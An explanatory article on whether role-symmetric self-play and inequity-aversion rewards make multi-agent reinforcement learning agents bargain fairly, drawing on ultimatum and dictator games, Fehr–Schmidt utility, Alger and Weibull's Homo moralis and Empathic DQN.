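# Role-symmetric self-play and inequity aversion in multi-agent reinforcement learning

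## What do role-symmetric self-play and inequity aversion mean?

Role-symmetric self-play and inequity aversion are two methods in multi-agent reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which several programs learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Role-symmetric self-play trains one agent against copies of itself, with the agent playing every role in the game equally often. In inequity aversion, the designer subtracts a penalty from an agent's reward whenever it differs from the other agents' rewards. Either method can produce agents that divide things fairly in training, but it's unclear how far that fairness lasts. For example, if an agent learns to bargain by playing every role and its owner then permanently gives it the best one, the agent can observe that it holds that role and may stop bargaining fairly.

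The question comes partly from a theory of human fairness. Binmore (2007), in *The Origins of Fair Play*, traces fairness to food sharing. Two foragers go out separately, and on a given day one is lucky and the other isn't. If they agree in advance how to share, neither knows who will be unlucky, so each has a selfish reason to want decent terms for that person. Binmore describes this as bargaining behind a "veil of uncertainty" and connects it with the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose the rules of a society without knowing their own place in it. Unlike the people in Rawls's thought experiment, the foragers don't have to imagine their uncertainty. Binmore (2001), in *How and Why Did Fairness Norms Evolve?*, cites the anthropologist Evans-Pritchard for the same idea, that people share because today's giver may be in need tomorrow.

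An agent that trains in every role looks a little like the forager. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them*, note that game theorists have long tied fairness to the premise that any participant might end up as any player, and find the same premise in self-play. But the likeness may be limited, because the foragers agree on one rule before they know their luck, whereas a trained agent can usually see its position before it acts. *Empathy Emerges Spontaneously in the Ultimatum Game*, a study of simulated evolution in small groups, found that some randomness in who takes which role was enough for fair behaviour to emerge. Its agents learned by imitating others, and according to the study, reinforcement learning might produce a different result.

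Theories of how human fairness evolved are also contested. *Models of the evolution of fairness in the ultimatum game* reviews 36 models from three decades and reports no consensus among them. Akdeniz and van Veelen (2023), in *Evolution and the ultimatum game*, rebuilt three of the best-known models and found that in two of them the original results came from a bias in the random mutations. Researchers also disagree about how fairness relates to power. Debove, Baumard and André, in *Evolution of equal division among unequal partners*, regard insensitivity to power as a hallmark of human fairness, meaning that the strong share even where they could coerce. Binmore holds that fairness norms evolved to balance power and never replaced it. If he is right, fairness should weaken wherever one side has no power.

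Such lopsided settings are common. In *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents*, Song, Cimpeanu and colleagues (2026) observe that most research lets individuals take both roles in an interaction, while employers and employees, or service providers and clients, mostly stay in one. Roles are also mostly fixed in hiring, negotiation and regulation, where AI agents already work.

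### Agents, policies and games

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes its situation, acts, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that brought more reward. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action based on what it observes. "Always offer half" is a policy, and so is "offer a tenth 90% of the time and half otherwise".

An agent multiplies a future reward by a discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1, for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 two steps away counts as 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 8.1 now. With γ = 0, it counts for nothing, so the agent has no reason to consider whether its partner will retaliate in the next round.

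Researchers model several agents learning together as a Markov game. In each state, all the agents act, and their joint action determines each agent's reward and, partly by chance, the next state. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, built one such game, Harvest, in which five agents pick apples on a grid. Apples grow back faster where more of them remain nearby, and a patch that the agents strip bare never recovers. Greedy picking now therefore lowers the reward everyone can get later. The one-round games below are the simple case, with no later state.

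A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can do better by changing only their own strategy. Driving on the left is an equilibrium in Britain, and driving on the right is one in France, because no driver gains by switching sides alone. A game can have many equilibria, and an equilibrium need not be good for anyone or fair to everyone.

### The ultimatum game and the dictator game

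A role is a position in a game with its own actions and payoffs. The ultimatum game, which Güth and colleagues introduced in 1982, has two roles. The proposer suggests how to split a pie of, say, 10, and the responder accepts or refuses. If the responder accepts, each takes the agreed share; if not, both get nothing.

A responder who cares only about its own payoff accepts any positive amount, so an equally selfish proposer offers the smallest unit, here 1, and keeps 9. *Fairness in the multi-proposer-multi-responder ultimatum game* summarises experiments in Western, industrialised societies, where people play differently. The most common offers are between 4 and 5 out of 10, and responders refuse offers below 2 about half the time.

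An even split can be a Nash equilibrium. If the responder's strategy is to refuse anything under 5, the proposer's best reply is to offer 5, and neither player gains by changing strategy alone. Game theorists usually reject this equilibrium because the threat to refuse isn't credible. A selfish responder who was actually offered 1 would accept it, since refusing would leave them with 0. Game theorists instead look for a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which every move is a best reply at the moment the player has to make it. Under this stricter requirement, the proposer again makes the tiny offer.

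The dictator game removes the responder's move. The dictator divides the 10, and the recipient gets whatever the dictator leaves.

The two games differ in leverage, which is the weaker agent's ability to reduce the other's payoff in response to unfair treatment, by refusing, punishing or withdrawing. A proposer who offers 1 loses its own 9 if the responder refuses, whereas a dictator who gives 1 always keeps 9. Leverage also varies in degree. *Chimpanzees and bonobos use social leverage in an ultimatum game* reports that, in earlier work with people, responders with a positive alternative demanded more and refused more often. For example, a selfish responder who would get 3 instead of 0 by refusing would turn down an offer of 2.

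Fixed power means that one agent permanently keeps the stronger role. The weaker agent may or may not have leverage. In the ultimatum game, a permanent proposer still has to consider that its offer may be refused. The model of Song and colleagues is of this type, with proposers and receivers in separate populations. In the dictator game, the recipient cannot refuse. A permanent proposer that makes fair offers may just be avoiding refusals, and only a game like the dictator game can rule that out.

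### Training in one role and training in all of them

Self-play is training in which an agent's partners or opponents are current or past copies of itself. It is simplest in games such as chess, where the program can flip the board and use the same policy for both sides. The textbook overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that self-play can provably reach a Nash equilibrium in zero-sum games with perfect information, where one side's gain is the other's loss and nothing is hidden. In other games, it may cycle without converging. The ultimatum game is not zero-sum, because a refusal leaves both players with less.

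Many games also have roles that differ in kind. *Reproducing AlphaZero on Tablut* (Lees, 2026) applies the self-play method behind the chess and Go program AlphaZero to a historical board game in which 16 attackers face 8 defenders and a king. The method worked once the network had separate outputs for each side, but training was unstable, and the network tended to forget one role while it learned the other. An agent that spends equal time in both roles may therefore not become equally skilled at them.

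Lees's network is an example of a role-conditioned policy, which observes its role and can act differently in each. Language models can do this with a prompt. *Breaking the Impasse* (2026) describes a training method in which one model plays both players and the system prompt specifies its current role. The method also keeps a separate baseline for each role, an estimate of what that role normally earns, and subtracts it from each result so that the model learns from good play rather than from being assigned the better role. A single network can therefore learn to behave quite differently in the two roles, and nothing in the setup requires it, as proposer, to treat responders in the way that would benefit it as a responder.

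The game-theoretic counterpart of training in all roles is the symmetrised game, an asymmetric game preceded by a fair draw of who takes which role. With two roles, each agent gets either one with probability ½ and receives that role's payoff. *Symmetric Decomposition of Asymmetric Games* (2017) contrasts this with the older approach of keeping one population per role, whose members never need to know how to play the other role. The draw equalises the players' prospects but doesn't change the game that follows, so in a dictator game, whoever draws the dictator's role still decides the split alone.

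In the experiments of Hughes and colleagues, each of the five agents is an independent learner that trains its own policy on its own experience, and no position in Harvest carries special powers. This set-up is easy to confuse with role-symmetric self-play, but no agent in it has ever held a stronger or weaker role than its neighbours, so cooperation among them can't show what training in every role would do.

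### Social dilemmas

Bargaining is about dividing a pie. In a social dilemma the agents' choices decide how large the pie is. Each agent gains by defecting, though all do better if all cooperate. The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, here with the payoffs that Binmore uses (the row agent's payoff comes first):

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
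| Agent defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

By defecting, an agent gets 3 instead of 2 if the other agent cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other agent defects. Mutual defection is thus the only Nash equilibrium, and it leaves both agents worse off than mutual cooperation would.

Hughes and colleagues use a slightly wider definition. Mutual cooperation must be better for a player than both mutual defection and cooperating alone, and players must be tempted to defect out of greed (defecting is better when most others cooperate) or fear (defecting is better when most others defect). The Prisoner's Dilemma has both temptations. The Stag Hunt, in which two hunters can bring down a stag only together, has only fear, because a hunter who trusts the other to cooperate does better by cooperating too.

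### The Fehr–Schmidt utility

The usual formula for inequity aversion comes from economics. Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, wanted to explain why the same people share in ultimatum games and act selfishly in competitive markets. They proposed that some people dislike unequal outcomes and will pay to reduce them. For N players with payoffs $r_1, \dots, r_N$, the utility of player i is

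$$U_i = r_i - \alpha_i D_i - \beta_i A_i$$

where D measures how far the player is behind and A how far it is ahead:

$$D_i = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j:\,r_j > r_i}(r_j - r_i), \qquad A_i = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j:\,r_i > r_j}(r_i - r_j)$$

The first term is the player's own payoff. The term with α is disadvantageous inequity aversion, a penalty for having less than others (loosely, envy). The term with β is advantageous inequity aversion, a penalty for having more than others (guilt). The sum in D covers the players who have more, and the sum in A covers those who have less. Dividing by N − 1 keeps the penalties from growing merely because the group is larger.

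Suppose two players receive rewards of 8 and 2, and both have α = 1 and β = 0.25. The gap is 6, so the richer player's utility is 8 − 0.25 × 6 = 6.5 and the poorer player's is 2 − 1 × 6 = −4. If these rewards come from an offer of 2 out of 10 in the ultimatum game, the responder does better to refuse, because refusal leaves both players with 0 and gives the responder a utility of 0. A responder with α = 1 accepts only offers above one third of the total, so in whole units the proposer has to offer at least 4.

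Suppose the same proposer plays the dictator game. Giving away one unit lowers its payoff by 1 and narrows the gap by 2, which is worth 2β. Giving therefore raises its utility only if β is above 0.5, so at β = 0.25 the dictator keeps all 10. Its offer drops from 4 to 0 even though its preferences haven't changed, because the recipient can't reject the offer and the recipient's α therefore no longer affects it.

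For people, Fehr and Schmidt require β to be at least 0, below 1 and no larger than α. At β = 1 a person would throw money away just to be less far ahead, which they find implausible. Designers of artificial agents can ignore these limits. Fehr and Schmidt also point out that their formula wrongly predicts that dictators give either half or nothing. In a 1994 experiment by Forsythe and colleagues, about 60 percent gave something in between. A penalty that grows faster as the gap widens would fix this.

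Fehr and Schmidt's formula also assumes that equality is the right benchmark, though this assumption is less noticed. They justify it by the conditions of the laboratory, where subjects arrive as equals and the experimenter assigns roles at random. This justification doesn't apply to an agent that permanently holds the strong role, so an equal benchmark needs a different argument in that case. The formula also covers only a single set of payoffs, and Hughes and colleagues adapted it to games in which rewards arrive over time.

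### Three meanings of fairness

Researchers use "fair" for at least three different results: equal shares, the largest total, and cooperation in a dilemma. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, mutual cooperation meets all three definitions, because both agents get 2 and the total of 4 is the highest possible. In other games, a result can meet one definition but not another. Every accepted split in the ultimatum game adds up to 10, so 9–1 has the same total as 5–5 but is less equal. A refused offer leaves both players with nothing, and mutual defection also gives both agents the same payoff, so a measure of equality alone would give both results the highest score.

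Cooperation can also produce unequal payoffs. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (2021) considers a game in which each of two players can give up some payoff to help the other, and one player's help is worth more. Suppose helping lowers the helper's payoff by 1, and the two kinds of help are worth 5 and 3. When both players help, one ends up with 4 and the other with 2. The paper treats outcomes in that proportion as fair, on the grounds that equal outcomes aren't necessarily fair between unequal players. Evolutionary theorists have mostly avoided the question of what is fair between unequal players. According to *On the evolutionary origins of equity*, the models that explain fairness by empathy, spite or alternating offers all equate it with equality, and it is unknown whether they can explain proportional shares.

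"Equal shares" can mean equal payoffs within each game or equal average payoffs across many games. *Securing Equal Share* (2024) uses the long-run sense. In a symmetric game with a constant total payoff, an agent has its equal share if its average payoff is at least the total divided by the number of players. Two agents that each keep 9 of 10 as proposer and accept 1 as responder meet that standard if they swap roles every round, since both average 5. If they stop swapping roles, the same policies give one agent 9 and the other 1 in every round.

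## Does playing every role give a learning agent a reason to be fair?

In a game that agents play only once, playing every role doesn't by itself give an agent a reason to be fair. If the agent can see which role it holds, it learns the most profitable behaviour for each role, just as two agents trained on one role each would. Designers can change the training to give the agent a reason to consider its partner, but most of these changes favour a larger combined payoff or a less risky one, and equal shares follow only under extra conditions.

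### Why the two roles separate

Call the stronger role A and the weaker role B. A policy π then has two parts, $\pi_A$ for what the agent does in role A and $\pi_B$ for what it does in role B. Self-play often uses a frozen copy of the agent as its partner, written π′ here. The copy stays fixed while the agent learns, and from time to time the training program replaces it with a newer version. If a fair draw assigns the roles, the agent's expected reward is

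$$J(\pi) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,u_A(\pi_A, \pi'_B) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,u_B(\pi'_A, \pi_B)$$

The first term covers the half of the games in which the agent plays A and the copy plays B, and the second covers the half in which they swap roles.

The agent's behaviour in role A appears only in the first term, and its behaviour in role B only in the second. Changing $\pi_A$ therefore has no effect on what the agent earns in role B, because the fixed copy plays role A in those games. To maximise J, the agent has to maximise each term separately, so in each role it learns the best response to the copy's behaviour in the other role. The factor of ½ doesn't affect these best responses. They would be the same if the agent drew role A nine times out of ten, although it would get less practice in role B.

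If training settles, the newest policy is a best response to its own copy. Then $\pi_A$ and $\pi_B$ are best responses to each other, so they form a Nash equilibrium of the original game. Conversely, self-play can settle at any equilibrium of the original game. The fair draw therefore leaves the set of equilibria unchanged, including the unfair ones.

Evolutionary game theorists worked this out for animals long before anyone applied it to software. Selten studied contests between opponents in different roles, such as a territory's owner and an intruder, in *A Note on Evolutionarily Stable Strategies in Asymmetric Animal Conflicts* (1988, first published in 1980). A strategy is evolutionarily stable if a population that uses it can resist a few mutants that use another. Selten showed that a stable strategy can't involve randomising when the two opponents always have different roles.

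The lecture notes *Evolution and the Theory of Games* (Geritz, 2011) start from the same expression as J and prove a closely related result. A strategy that depends on the role is evolutionarily stable exactly when it is a strict Nash equilibrium, meaning that any player who changes strategy does worse. The proof considers a mutant that differs from the rest of the population only in role B. The mutant earns the same as everyone else in role A, so only its earnings in role B can differ. If those are the same too, selection doesn't remove it, because players in role B never meet each other and so the mutant's new behaviour can't put it at a disadvantage.

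Geritz applies this to the hawk–dove game, in which hawks fight, doves give way to hawks, and two doves split the resource. Suppose the resource is worth 4, an injury costs 6, and the stronger animal wins 90% of fights. If the stronger animal plays hawk and the weaker one plays dove, they get 4 and 0, so an animal that is stronger half the time averages 2. If both play dove, each gets 2, which gives the same average. But the even split is unstable, because the stronger animal can get 4 by switching to hawk. When the stronger animal is nearly certain to win, the only stable strategy is to play hawk when stronger and dove when weaker.

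Researchers can also find the equilibria of an asymmetric game without building the symmetrised one, which grows quickly with the number of agents. *Symmetric Decomposition of Asymmetric Games* splits the game into two smaller symmetric games, one using only role A's payoffs and one using only role B's. If a pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium of the original game, role B's strategy is an equilibrium of the game with A's payoffs, and role A's strategy is an equilibrium of the game with B's payoffs.

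For example, suppose two people want to spend the evening together, but A prefers the opera (3 for A and 2 for B) and B prefers the cinema (2 for A and 3 for B). If they go to different places, both get 0. In the equilibrium where both randomise, B goes to the opera with probability 2/5, which makes A's expected payoff the same at either place (3 × 2/5 = 2 × 3/5). This probability depends only on A's payoffs. The decomposition describes equilibria, not how agents learn to reach them. Like the fair draw, it does not change the original equilibria, whether or not they are fair.

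### The dictator game and the ultimatum game

In the dictator game with a pie of 10, suppose the agent gives away x when it is the dictator, and the copy gives away x′. The objective becomes

$$J = \tfrac{1}{2}(10 - x) + \tfrac{1}{2}x'$$

Each unit the agent gives away lowers its average reward by ½, and the agent cannot affect x′, so its best choice is x = 0.

Suppose training begins with an even split. The agent and its copy both give 5, so the agent averages 5. The agent then learns to keep everything. It gets 10 as dictator and still receives 5 from the copy, so its average rises to 7.5. When the program updates the copy, the copy keeps everything too, and the agent's average falls back to 5. The agent now gets 10 as dictator and 0 as recipient. It can't improve on this, because giving would only reduce the 10 and the recipient has no move to make. A designer who monitored only the average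 reward couldn't distinguish this selfish policy from the fair one it started with.

In *Homo Moralis*, Alger and Weibull (2013) analyse an ultimatum game in which chance decides who proposes. They find that a 50/50 split is one of many equilibria, even for purely selfish players.

The even split also isn't a strict equilibrium, because a responder that refuses everything below 5, but only ever receives offers of 5, would earn just as much if it were willing to accept 4. By Geritz's result, the even split therefore isn't evolutionarily stable. If the smallest possible offer is 1 and each responder has a single cut-off, the only strict equilibrium is for the proposer to offer 1 and the responder to accept it.

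### Hiding the role until after the choice

The separation argument depends on the agent knowing its role. Avoiding the argument's conclusion requires hiding the role and also making the agent's choice apply in both roles, so that the agent picks one division of the pie and a coin flip decides which share it gets. Hiding the role isn't enough on its own. Suppose the agent names an amount x before it learns whether it is the dictator. If x counts only when the agent turns out to be the dictator, the objective is still ½(10 − x) + ½x′, and the best x is still 0.

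Under this rule, the average is ½(10 − x) + ½x = 5 for every x, so the agent no longer has a reason to prefer 10/0 over 5/5, or 5/5 over 10/0.

Risk aversion can give an agent that plays every role a reason to be fair. A risk-averse agent prefers a certain reward of 5 to an even chance of 10 or 0. A simple way to model this is to make its utility the square root of its reward. The table compares this model with expected reward and with the maximin rule, which ranks options by their worst outcome. The last row shows an option with a larger total.

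| Shares | Average reward | Average square root of reward | Worst share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 5 |
| 9 and 1 | 5 | 2.00 | 1 |
| 10 and 0 | 5 | 1.58 | 0 |
| 20 and 1 | 10.5 | 2.74 | 1 |

When the total payoff is fixed, the risk-averse agent chooses the even split. But it prefers payoffs of 20 and 1 to payoffs of 5 and 5, because the larger total makes up for the risk. Only maximin always chooses the split that gives the worse-off position the most.

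Philosophers and economists have argued about the same choice of rule. Rawls held that people who didn't know their place in society would use maximin. Harsanyi, who had used the same thought experiment in the 1950s, before Rawls's first paper on it, replied in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975) that rational people would maximise expected utility. In one of his examples, a person in New York can take a dull job there or an excellent one in Chicago, but the Chicago job requires a flight, and the plane might crash. Under maximin, the person must refuse the Chicago job however small the chance of a crash, which Harsanyi considers highly irrational.

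Harsanyi's moral examples are harder to judge. In one, a doctor has enough antibiotic for only one of two patients with pneumonia. One patient is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would gain a few months. Rawls's maximin rule gives the drug to the cancer patient, who is worse off. Harsanyi would give it to the other patient, because it does more good there. Readers may disagree with him about this case, but a standard learning agent follows his rule because it maximises expected reward. Behind a veil of ignorance, such an agent would maximise the average reward across roles.

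A designer who wants risk aversion therefore has to build it in. If the square root applies to the payoff of each game, the agent prefers 5/5. If it applies to the total over a thousand games, good and bad draws nearly cancel out and the preference almost disappears. In both cases, the preference depends on the agent not knowing its role. An agent that continues to learn after it can see that it is the dictator compares √10 = 3.16 with √5 = 2.24 and keeps all 10.

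### Updating both copies at once

In ordinary self-play, the agent treats its partner's behaviour as fixed even though the partner is a copy of itself. A designer could instead let every change to the policy affect both seats at once. The copy π′ then becomes π, and the objective is

$$J(\pi) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[u_A(\pi_A, \pi_B) + u_B(\pi_A, \pi_B)\right]$$

The agent's average payoff across the two roles is half the total payoff, so it learns to maximise the total. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it learns to cooperate, because mutual cooperation gives the highest total. In the dictator game, the total is 10 whatever the dictator does, so the agent has no preference between 5/5 and 10/0. If each unit tripled in value when the dictator gave it away, the agent would give away all 10, leaving the shares at 0 and 30. If half of every gift were lost on the way, it would give nothing.

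In the ultimatum game, both players get nothing if the responder refuses, so an agent that maximises their total payoff learns to accept any offer. This is harmless while both players are copies of the same agent. But because the agent never refuses, a proposer that trained differently could exploit it.

An agent that updates both copies may not find the largest total either. In *Evolution in Partnership Games, an Equivalence Result*, Schlag (1994) studied games in which both players always receive the same payoff, as they do here when each copy's reward is half the total. He showed that the stable outcomes are the locally efficient ones, where no small change in the strategy can raise the payoff. Suppose both players get 2 if both go right, 1 if both go left, and 0 otherwise. A population that always goes left is stable, because going right gives a higher payoff only if enough others also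 switch.

Alger and Weibull's theory covers the whole range between a frozen copy and a joint update. They give their imagined moral person, *Homo moralis*, the utility

$$U_\kappa(x, y) = (1 - \kappa)\,V(x, y) + \kappa\,V(x, x)$$

where V(x, y) is the payoff to someone who plays strategy x against strategy y. The first part is ordinary self-interest. The second is the payoff this person would get if everyone played x, and Alger and Weibull compare it with Kant's demand to act only on rules that one could want everybody to follow. The weight κ is the degree of morality. In a game with a fair draw of roles, κ = 0 gives the objective of an agent facing a frozen copy, and κ = 1 gives that of an agent that updates both copies.

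They apply this to a dictator game with random roles, in which each extra unit of wealth is worth less than the one before. With a pie of 10 and square-root utility, their condition for the best gift works out as

$$x = \frac{10\kappa^2}{1 + \kappa^2}$$

The dictator gives nothing at κ = 0, 2 at κ = ½ and 5 at κ = 1. If utility is linear, the dictator gives nothing at any κ below 1 and is indifferent at κ = 1. An even split therefore requires both full morality (κ = 1) and diminishing marginal utility. Giving insures the players against drawing the poor role, and Alger and Weibull say that the ultimate reason for giving in this model isn't a concern for fairness.

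Their main claim is that evolution favours a κ equal to the assortativity of matching, which is how much more likely individuals are to meet their own type than they would be by chance. Assortativity is ½ for siblings and 0 when everyone meets at random. According to the paper, preferences in asymmetric games evolve behind a veil of ignorance about roles. But with random matching κ is still 0 and the dictator still gives nothing, so the veil alone doesn't produce sharing.

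Self-play resembles perfectly assortative matching, since an agent meets only copies of itself, but its effect depends on how the agent improves. If the agent improves against a frozen copy, its updates don't account for its partner soon changing in the same way, so it behaves as if κ were 0. If a designer trained many variants, let each play only against exact copies of itself, and kept the highest earners, selection would favor high V(x, x), and κ would be 1.

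The evolutionary claim is contested. *Homo Moralis and Regular Altruists* gives a counterexample to the central result and a way to repair it. It also shows that the result fails if players can randomise or coordinate on asymmetric equilibria. This dispute is about which preferences evolve, so it doesn't affect the calculation of what an agent with a given κ would do.

Even a fully moral agent can be a poor partner for someone who isn't its copy. In another of Alger and Weibull's examples, two players get something only if they choose different actions. The one who picks the first action gets 2 and the other gets 1. A visitor arrives in a country where everyone picks the first action. A selfish visitor picks the second, which gives the local player 2. A fully moral visitor (κ = 1) chooses at random, because that is the best rule for two identical players without roles, and the local player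 gets only 1 on average.

Alger and Weibull also expect people who can distinguish between kinds of interaction to have a separate degree of morality for each, for example high within the family and low in the market. An artificial agent that could distinguish games against copies of itself from games against strangers might similarly learn to behave differently in each.

### Sharing weights between the roles

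The argument so far assumes that the agent can change its behaviour in one role without changing it in the other. That may not hold if one neural network plays both roles. An update that improves its proposals may also alter its responses, so habits learned in one role could carry over to the other. This doesn't necessarily make the agent more considerate, and in Lees's Tablut network the carryover took the form of forgetting.

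An extreme case shows how spillover could lead to fairness. Suppose a single number, m, controls both roles in the ultimatum game. The agent offers m as proposer and refuses anything below m as responder. If nothing is random, any value of m can be an equilibrium, because an agent with a higher m than its copy refuses the copy's offers, and one with a lower m makes offers that the copy refuses.

Now suppose that the copy's number, z, varies a little from game to game. The agent's expected reward is

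$$J(m) = \tfrac{1}{2}(10 - m)\Pr(z \le m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[z\,\mathbf{1}(z \ge m)\right]$$

The first term is what the agent earns as proposer when the copy accepts, and the second is what it earns as responder from the offers it accepts. The symbol **1** equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. If z is spread evenly within 1 of its usual value, the best reply to a copy centred on 2 is m = 3, and the best reply to a copy centred on 3 is m = 4. As the copy catches up, m settles at 4.5, close to an even split. When offers are around 2, a proposer whose offer is refused loses about 8, while the responder who refuses it loses only about 2, so the agent gains by raising m until the two losses are nearly equal.

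This result depends on both the veto and the forced link between the roles. In the dictator game, the recipient makes no decisions, so the network learns no behavior in that role that could carry over to the other. A network that can observe its role and has enough capacity can also break the link, because it earns more by accepting every offer as responder and choosing its own offers separately. Real networks fall somewhere between complete linkage and complete separation. Experiments are needed to determine how much behavior carries over between roles, and whether this makes an agent more generous or just worse at one of them.

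### Valuing the other agent's position

Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019) took a more direct approach in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* by making the other agent's situation part of what the learner tries to improve. They started from a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates the Q-value of each action, which is the total future reward the learner can expect after taking it. Their version, Empathic DQN, has two such networks. The first estimates the learner's own reward. The second also takes the other agent into account, and the learner uses this second network to choose its actions.

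After each step, the program builds an imaginary state in which the two agents have swapped places. The first network estimates how much reward the learner could expect there, and the program treats the answer as an estimate of how well the neighbour is doing. The second network then learns to predict a weighted average:

$$w\left[r + \gamma \max_a Q(\text{next state}, a)\right] + (1 - w)\,\gamma \max_a Q(\text{swapped state}, a)$$

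Here r is the reward the agent has just received, and w is its selfishness. The method is an ordinary DQN when w = 1, and the agent considers only its estimate of the neighbour's reward when w = 0.

Unlike the veil of ignorance, this term still applies when the agent can see that it holds the stronger position and never expects to occupy the weaker one. In a dictator game with square-root utility, an agent that weighted the two positions this way would give 5 at w = 0.5, 1 at w = 0.75 and nothing at w = 1. With linear utility, it would give nothing at any w above 0.5, so diminishing returns matter here too.

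Bussmann and colleagues tested the method in two small grid worlds. In the first, a robot shares a room with a cat that moves at random. If they collide, whichever is above or to the right harms the other. The robot earns 1 for every step it survives, up to 500 steps, with no penalty for harming the cat. Less selfish robots harmed the cat less often and eventually learned to survive without harming it. But they learned more slowly and survived for fewer steps on average, because a robot that gets rid of the cat removes the only danger in the room.

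In the second world, a robot and a randomly moving human collect nine batteries. An agent's first battery is worth 1.0, its second 0.9, its third 0.8 and so on. Bussmann and colleagues measured equality as twice the smaller of the two agents' total rewards divided by their sum, which gives 1 for equal rewards and 0 if one agent gets everything. Equality was highest at w = 0.5. With w = 1 the robot hoarded batteries, and with w = 0.25 it collected fewer than the human.

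The diminishing value of the batteries explains much of this result. Nine batteries are worth 5.4 to a single owner, but 7.4 in total if one agent has five and the other four. Sharing therefore increased both total value and equality, and the experiment doesn't show what the method would do if total value were fixed. Each result is also an average over only five runs, and the neighbours didn't learn, so they couldn't take advantage of a generous robot.

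The method assumes that the other agent wants what the learner wants. This is reasonable for physical harm, since a fall that damages one robot would probably damage another, but less reasonable for tastes and tasks. Bussmann and colleagues give the example of a robot that earns a reward for plugging itself into a wall, which would do nothing for a cat.

Swapping places may also fail to capture a difference in power. The imaginary state reflects the other agent's weakness only when that weakness comes from its position. If the other agent is slow, poor or badly informed, a learner that imagines itself in the same position with its own abilities will overestimate how well the other agent is doing. The program also needed hand-written code to construct the swapped state, which it did even when the cat was outside the robot's field of view.

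*EMOTE* (2023) replaced the hand-built swap with a learned one. Its network translates the other agent's situation into an "empathetic state", a comparable situation for the learner. In one environment, a button determines which of two agents can harm the other. When the other agent could harm the learner, the network tended to produce a state where the learner could harm the other agent, and vice versa. So a network can learn at least a simple reversal of power from experience. The learner still judges the translated situation by its own reward function, and the method still assumes that both agents want similar things.

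### Where training in every role does help

The best argument for role-symmetric training is that it gives an agent knowledge it would otherwise lack. An agent that has only ever been a proposer has no reliable estimate of what it is like to be a responder, and an empathic reward can't work properly without one. Bussmann and colleagues noticed a version of this problem and suggested rewarding the agent for visiting situations like its neighbour's, so that its estimates for the swapped states rest on experience. Training in every role would provide that experience automatically, and the empathic reward would give the agent a reason to use it.

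Roles can also help agents coordinate. In the game where two players get 2 and 1 only if they choose different actions, identical players without roles can only randomise, and at the stable rate they average ⅔ each. If a public draw makes one of them player 1 and the other player 2, they can follow a convention about who takes which action and average 1.5 each. The roles don't need to affect payoffs. *Strict and Symmetric Correlated Equilibria Are the Distributions of the ESS's* shows that when they don't, the stable outcomes are those that players could reach by following a shared random signal.

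Animals usually follow the convention that the owner of a territory fights and the intruder gives way, but Geritz describes a social spider that leaves its own hole when an intruder arrives and then drives another spider out of the next one.

A convention of this kind is fair only while the draw continues. If one agent becomes player 1 permanently, it gets 2 in every game and its partner gets 1. The partner would get 0 by breaking the convention, so the agents stay coordinated and the inequality persists. If the roles keep changing after training, the agent in the stronger role may later meet the same partner while in the weaker role, which gives it a selfish reason for restraint that doesn't exist in a game played once.

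## Does fairness learned by taking turns survive when the roles are fixed?

Taking turns can give a selfish agent a reason to be generous, but that reason weakens the longer one agent keeps the strong role, and disappears if the role is permanent. Even so, learning agents with permanent roles have reached even splits in simulated ultimatum games. These agents had never swapped roles, so the most likely cause is the responder's power to refuse an offer.

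### How long the strong role lasts

This example is an illustration, not a published result. Two agents meet in every round, and one of them holds the strong role. The strong agent can give up c so that the weak agent gains b, where b is larger than c. The weak agent has no move. After each round, the agents keep their roles with probability s, called role persistence, and otherwise swap. Each agent gives whenever it is strong, until one of them declines. After that, neither gives again.

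While the giving lasts, the discounted future reward of an agent depends on its current role:

$$V_{\text{strong}} = -c + \gamma\left[s\,V_{\text{strong}} + (1-s)\,V_{\text{weak}}\right]$$

$$V_{\text{weak}} = b + \gamma\left[s\,V_{\text{weak}} + (1-s)\,V_{\text{strong}}\right]$$

An agent that declines pays nothing and receives nothing from then on, so its total is 0. Giving is therefore an equilibrium only if $V_{\text{strong}}$ is at least 0. At the tipping point it is exactly 0 and drops out of both equations. This leaves $V_{\text{weak}} = b/(1-\gamma s)$ and $c = \gamma(1-s)V_{\text{weak}}$. Combining them gives the condition

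$$\gamma \ge \frac{c}{(1-s)\,b + s\,c}$$

The table shows the lowest γ that satisfies the condition. The middle column uses c = 2 and b = 6. The last column is for a dictator who gives away half of a pie of 10 and whose utility is the square root of its reward.

| Who holds the strong role next | c = 2, b = 6 | Half of a pie of 10, square-root utility |
|---|---|---|
| Always the other agent (s = 0) | 1/3 | 0.41 |
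| Either, by a fair draw (s = ½) | 1/2 | 0.59 |
| Usually the same agent (s = 0.9) | 5/6 | 0.88 |
| Always the same agent (s = 1) | never below 1 | never below 1 |

Under strict alternation, an agent gives up 2 now and gets 6 in the next round, which is worthwhile even for a fairly impatient agent. With s = 0.9, the strong role lasts ten rounds on average, so an agent may give up 2 many times before it gets anything back. An agent with γ = 0.9 has no reason to give once the strong role lasts more than 18 rounds on average. If the roles are permanent, no agent with γ below 1 gives.

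The recipient also has to gain more from the gift than the giver loses. When two agents divide a fixed pie and care only about their average share, the giver loses exactly what the recipient gains, so b equals c and the threshold is 1 at every value of s. Even agents that alternate as dictator then have no reason to share, because a unit kept today is worth more than the same unit received tomorrow. Square-root utility can make b larger than c. A dictator who gives away half of 10 loses 0.93 in utility, while the recipient gains 2.24.

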